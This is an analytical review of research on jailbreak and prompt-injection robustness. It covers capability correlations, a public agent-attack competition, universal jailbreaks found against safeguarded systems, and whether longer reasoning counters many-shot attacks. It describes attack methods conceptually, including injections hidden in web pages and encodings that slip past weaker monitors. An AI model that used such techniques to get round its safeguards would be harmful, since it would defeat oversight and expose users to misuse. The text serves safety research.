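Panfilov and colleagues present their result as consistent with *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which they cite as finding that human-like jailbreaks tend to succeed less often against more capable models. But *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites the same paper as finding that models pretrained with more computing power tend to be less robust.

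Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. If they don't, a developer could present an improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing". They tested 26 open chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a method for finding the main direction in which scores vary, to give each model a single capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking by capability. For the 21 models whose training compute they could estimate, they also compared the safety rankings with the ranking by compute.

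They also converted the safety scores so that a higher number always means a safer model. For jailbreaks, the score is the share of attacks that fail, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to resist a smaller share of attacks.

| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.815 | 0.861 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.655 | 0.692 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.458 | 0.485 |
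| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 | −0.152 |
| TAP | −0.428 | −0.225 |
| GCG | −0.284 | −0.092 |

The jailbreak results support Zaremba and colleagues' reading. Panfilov and colleagues appear to have misread a negative correlation with robustness as a negative correlation with attack success, which would mean the opposite. More capable models did better only on the first three tests in the table, which aren't jailbreaks. ANLI consists of reading questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, and the other two add typos, paraphrases and similar changes to ordinary language tasks.

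Even those three tests are weak measures of robustness, because a model needs general ability to answer the questions at all. Scores on the unaltered tasks behind AdvGLUE had a correlation of 0.617 with capability, almost the same as AdvGLUE scores did, so the alterations added little to what those tasks already measured.

The jailbreak correlations are also weak. With 26 models, chance alone would produce a rank correlation stronger than about 0.39, positive or negative, one time in twenty. Only the TAP result exceeds that, and none of the correlations with training compute is large enough to rule out chance. Zaremba and colleagues cite the sign of the correlations correctly, but the evidence for a real decline is weak.

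Ren and colleagues used attack prompts that HarmBench's researchers had already prepared, whereas Panfilov and colleagues' attackers adapted to each target. A weak model might fail to follow a complicated ready-made prompt and so look robust, which would lower the correlation. The studies also tested different models, and Ren and colleagues included no closed commercial ones. Such different conditions could reasonably produce opposite trends, but the earlier study doesn't confirm the later one.

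### What happened when people did the attacking

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, describes a public competition to attack AI agents, which use tools to act on a user's behalf. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by disclosing another person's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to break its rules on every kind of task.

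Attacks through direct conversation succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while prompt injections hidden in material such as web pages or log files succeeded in 27.1%. Neither figure is directly comparable to a HarmBench jailbreak rate, because breaking a shop's pricing rules isn't the same as giving dangerous information.

The researchers then collected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per task, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of tasks. With ten attempts, most models broke them on nearly every task, so the difference between robust and weak models almost disappeared.

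More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but individual comparisons didn't follow the trend. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different robustness. According to the researchers, GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o. It scored higher on capability benchmarks but wasn't proportionally more robust. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, so an attack that worked on one often worked on another. We would expect this if robustness came largely from a developer's training methods.

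The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with their resistance to attacks from the competition. GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, which could easily be due to chance if the comparison covered the same 19 models.

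Panfilov and colleagues' R² of 0.83 could be consistent with the competition's result. Their targets ranged from models with 1 billion parameters or fewer to leading commercial systems, while the competition included only leading models at the time. Correlations usually shrink when the range of capability is narrower. Height, for example, might predict success at basketball well in the general population but poorly within a professional team. Panfilov and colleagues also left out their four outliers. For a company choosing between leading models, the competition is more relevant, and it suggests that benchmark scores are a poor guide to security.

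### The model and the system around it

A commercial chatbot usually includes more than one model. An input classifier may check the user's prompt before the main model answers, and an output classifier may check the answer before the user sees it. These filters can stop an attack that would work on the main model alone. Panfilov and colleagues tested the commercial models through online services that may have had such filters, so their results could partly reflect the filters rather than the models.

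The UK AI Security Institute tests such systems by looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on many harmful requests. Its tests covered models released up to October 2025, and it found universal jailbreaks in every system. According to the report, these jailbreaks obtained information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards, which fits the low jailbreak tax that Zhu and colleagues measured in the most capable models they tested. However, the time needed to find them varied enormously. The table combines figures from the report and from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies (2025).

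| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, different kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The second row best separates capability from protection. The model is the same in both cases, so its general capability can't explain the thirtyfold difference in effort. Davies attributes the difference to companies' deliberate investment in protecting against biological misuse. He says his team has not seen evidence that models have improved mainly because smarter ones understand their situation well enough to resist attack, as researchers once expected.

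The first row needs more caution because an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack, while the 7 hours included developing a new one. The shorter figure leaves out the work of inventing the first attack, so the real difference in difficulty may be less than fortyfold. Davies calls time a rough measure. It also depends on the skill of the institute's team, which has developed more sophisticated attacks as defences have improved.

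The UK AI Security Institute attributes the improvement to several layers of defence, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations in real time, and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a method of safety training. It also credits faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Because companies introduced these measures alongside more capable models, someone looking only at release dates or benchmark scores could easily attribute the improvement to capability.

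Greater capability can even make the whole system less secure if the safeguards don't keep up, as Alexander Wei and colleagues warned in 2023. The institute gives the example of a conversation in a language or encoding that the main model understands but a weaker monitoring model doesn't.

Filters also protect only systems that a company runs. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the filters and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people already have. Consistent with this, the institute reports much less progress for open models, which took about as long to attack as the less protected commercial systems.

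## Does more reasoning before answering protect a model?

Besides training a model to refuse and placing filters around it, a developer can let it reason for longer. A reasoning model writes intermediate text, sometimes thousands of tokens, before it gives its final answer. The longer this text is, the more inference-time compute the model uses, meaning computing power spent while answering. Unlike model size, inference-time compute can be increased without training a new model.

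### Many-shot attacks on arithmetic

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tried the many-shot attack on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's early reasoning models, without adversarially training them for these tests. Each prompt contained a mathematics problem (a sum, a product or a competition question) and a marked block of text that the model was told to ignore.

The attacker controlled only the block, and filled it with similar problems paired with wrong answers. In some tests the wrong answer was always 42. In others it was the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The examples also contained text urging the model to answer in this way, so the attack relied on persuasion as well as in-context learning.

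The researchers varied the length of the attack and the amount of reasoning. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length, the success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned more. All nine combinations of task and goal followed this pattern, and the results for the two models were similar.

Attack success didn't always fall steadily as reasoning increased. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then succeeded less often. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning the model couldn't work out what the attacker wanted, much as a weak model can't decipher a heavily disguised request.

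In a published sample of the reasoning, from an attack with 22 examples, the model recognises the pattern and considers answering 42, but then returns to the instruction to ignore the block and multiplies the two numbers correctly. A developer would want this behaviour from a defence that leaves in-context learning intact, although one sample isn't enough to tell how often it happens.

These results don't establish whether the attacker or the defender gains an advantage when attacks and reasoning both get longer. If the odds of a successful attack were proportional to n/r², where n is the length of the attack and r is the length of the reasoning, the defender could cancel a fourfold increase in n by doubling r. If the odds were proportional to n²/r, the defender would need four times as much reasoning each time the attacker doubled n. In both cases, the odds of success tend to zero as r grows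 with n fixed. The researchers plotted their results but didn't fit a formula that would distinguish such cases.

### Requests that a policy doesn't clearly forbid

Zaremba and colleagues also used many-shot attacks on harmful requests from StrongREJECT and found that more reasoning gave no clear protection. The attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% of the time on reworded ones.

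After reading the replies, the researchers concluded that many of the apparent successes were not clear violations. For example, the automated grader counted the reply to one reworded question about plagiarism as harmful, although it was a general discussion with nothing illegal in it. When the researchers had another model search for effective wordings, it found one within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing the harmful intent from the request. A model that reasons well about the policy should answer the new wording if the policy allows it.

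That explanation is plausible, but the researchers support it with sample replies rather than a count, so some of the successful attacks may have been real failures by the model. Their results were better on 60 requests that clearly violated OpenAI's policies. They combined each request with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the model on the worst tenth of its replies. This score improved almost steadily with more reasoning, so the benefit isn't limited to arithmetic.

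### Four conditions for a safe answer

According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model needs four things to respond safely under attack:

- It can separate the parts of its prompt, such as instructions and untrusted data.
- A specification exists that sets out what the model should allow and how it should resolve conflicts.
- The model knows this specification, from its training or from the prompt.
- It can apply the specification to a particular case, including cases unlike those in its training.

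They claim that reasoning only helps the model apply the specification. They compare the model to a judge, who may make better decisions with more time but can't fix a badly written law.

The arithmetic prompts already met the other three conditions. They marked the untrusted text and stated the rule where the model could read it. Each problem also had one correct answer, which the model could work out without the examples.

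A many-shot attack on a chatbot is different because the user usually supplies both the examples and the final request. Nothing marks the examples as untrusted, and a model that ignored all examples from users would lose the benefits of in-context learning. The model has to infer that these examples are suspicious. The policy on whether to answer the final request may also be vague. Success on arithmetic therefore shows that reasoning can help a model follow a clear rule despite hundreds of contrary examples, but not that the model will find the right rule when nobody has stated it.

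### What human attackers had to spend

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued at each level until they had 20 successful prompts. The researchers then tested each level with the prompts that had succeeded at the other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
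| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but they succeeded at every level. Each average comes from only 20 successes, so the small differences between the middle levels could easily be chance. Resistance to prompts from other levels barely improved above the third level.

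An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues combined this with a 64-example many-shot attack on several tasks. It made the attack much more effective against o1-mini but had less effect on o1-preview, though the researchers warn that other prompts might work better on o1-preview. A developer could watch for unusually short reasoning to detect such attacks.

At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was among the longest 5% than when it was of median length. In these cases, the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. Requesting more reasoning still made attacks less successful on average.

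### Why the benefit may depend on training

More reasoning helped less against altered images. In tests of a version of o1 that accepts images, the success rate of attacks optimised for other models fell from 46% at the lowest level of reasoning shown to 39% at the highest. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model can't apply a rule to an input it can't interpret properly. They hypothesise that extra compute adds more robustness when the components of the attacked data are closer to the model's training data.

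The researchers tested this on three related models that accept images: LLaVA, which had no adversarial training; FARE, which had a little; and Delta2, which had a lot. The attack adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. To use more compute, they repeated a defensive instruction in the prompt up to five times. The table shows the average number of steps before the attack succeeded.

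| Model | Large changes, no instruction | Five repetitions | Small changes, no instruction | Five repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.2 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 6.7 | 9.2 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 25.4 | 63.2 | Attack failed | Attack failed |

When the changes were large, the instruction made Delta2 about two and a half times harder to attack but gave the other models little extra protection. FARE benefited more when the changes were small, and so closer to those it had seen in training. This fits the hypothesis, although repeating an instruction is not the same as reasoning.

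In another test, the models classified 200 attacked images with and without writing out their reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% for LLaVA, from 56% to 65.5% for FARE and from 62% to 73% for Delta2. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as significant, because they set a strict threshold of 0.01 and the p-value for LLaVA was 0.042. They don't report testing whether LLaVA's gain was smaller than the others. Model size didn't seem to explain the gains. On a harder version of the task, a Llama model with 90 billion parameters and no added adversarial training improved only from 27% to 27.5%.

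For many-shot attacks, the hypothesis predicts that reasoning will help most in models whose training included similar attacks. Training-based defences and reasoning would then strengthen each other. McDonald and colleagues didn't test this prediction, however. The comparison with images may also be misleading, because a many-shot prompt is ordinary readable text, and a model may interpret every example correctly and still follow the pattern.

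### Smaller gains on openly harmful requests

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, either cutting the reasoning off or prompting the model to continue. Longer reasoning helped against prompt injection. For example, QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the planted instructions at the shortest limit and about 75% at the longest. The prompts told the models to ignore such instructions, much as in the arithmetic tests.

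Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, however. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning limit. The requests contained no many-shot attack, so this test doesn't show whether reasoning would counteract harmful examples.

Reasoning may help more when a harmful purpose is hard to see. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested requests whose purpose became clear only when the model combined information from different parts of the prompt. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from low to high increased the share of safe replies from 72% to 92% in short prompts, and from 12% to 63% in prompts of 64,000 tokens. Most of the gain in short prompts came from the step from low to medium effort.

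In a smaller version of the model, with 16,000-token prompts, the share of replies that failed to recognise the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. Here, reasoning helped the model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case. But the final request in a standard many-shot attack is openly harmful, so failing to recognise the harm is probably not the main reason the attack works. The large gains Fu and colleagues found in long prompts may therefore not carry over to these attacks.

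### Can longer reasoning make refusals weaker?

Some studies find that reasoning makes models easier to jailbreak. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. The table shows the success rates for one of the attacks it tested, Wei and colleagues' In-Context Attack with a single harmful example.

| Model | AdvBench, reasoning off | On | HarmBench, reasoning off | On |
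|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 95.0% | 97.3% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.6% | 55.2% | 62.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.6% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 7.5% |

Reasoning raised the attack's success rate in three of the four models and lowered it in the 1.7B model. Model size affected the rate much more than reasoning did. That doesn't contradict Anil and colleagues, because a test with one example can't measure how fast the success rate would rise with hundreds.

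Yang counted a reply as harmful only if three judge models agreed. However, a sample reply in the judges' instructions includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. If the judges also saw the reasoning in the tests, some of the increase could come from harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer. (The success rates for another of the attacks are almost identical on AdvBench and HarmBench, which suggests a copying error.)

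Yang also found that harmful replies tended to follow longer reasoning. The extra length may be a result of complying rather than a cause, since complying takes more planning than refusing. About 80% of the harmful replies contained phrases from a list of refusal terms, which Yang takes as evidence that the models knew the requests were harmful. But the list includes ordinary expressions such as "never" and "is not".

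*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that an internal signal associated with refusal weakened in Qwen3-14B as its reasoning grew longer. By contrast, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites work by Yin and colleagues in which many poorly aligned models identified harmful prompts and kept a tendency to refuse through most of their reasoning, but lost it just before answering.

The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. In *RAPO* (2026), models that refused had spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety than models that gave in, and this share fell as attacks became more complex. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) found that cutting the reasoning short was largely ineffective as a defence in models that accept images, while steering the reasoning towards safety in its early steps worked much better.

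Longer reasoning can also do harm if other people can read it. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something dangerous, the chance that L tokens reveal it at least once is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each reasoning token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, robustness on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as reasoning grew longer. Hiding the reasoning removes most of this risk unless the model can use tools while it reasons. In a simulation of such tool use, the share of cases in which Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe actions fell from 100% to about 87%.

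### A higher price or a different picture?

In the arithmetic tests, more reasoning made many-shot attacks harder, but adding examples still made them more likely to succeed at a given level of reasoning. There is only modest evidence that reasoning makes attacks harder when the requests are harmful. The clearest estimate, the doubling in human attackers' attempts, didn't come from many-shot attacks.

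A success rate near zero could also hide a continuing rise in the probability of harmful answers, as it did with few examples in Claude 2.0. Measuring that probability is harder in a reasoning model, because the final answer a depends on the reasoning text z that comes before it:

P(a | prompt) = Σ P(z | prompt) × P(a | prompt, z)

The sum runs over every reasoning text the model might write, so researchers would have to estimate it from many samples, whereas Anil and colleagues read the probabilities from a single pass. None of these studies reports how reasoning changes the intercept or the exponent of the many-shot power law.

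A developer pays for adversarial training once per model, but pays for extra reasoning on every request, including harmless ones, unless the developer can tell which requests need it. Extra reasoning often improves ordinary answers too, so developers have other reasons to pay for it.

It is unclear whether larger models benefit more from reasoning. The combined attack that shortened reasoning worked less well on o1-preview than on the smaller o1-mini. By contrast, *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted irrelevant or harmful thoughts into models' reasoning and found that the smallest model in each family was the most robust. To settle the question for many-shot attacks, researchers would have to vary model size, reasoning length and the number of harmful examples together, using requests that clearly violate the models' policies.
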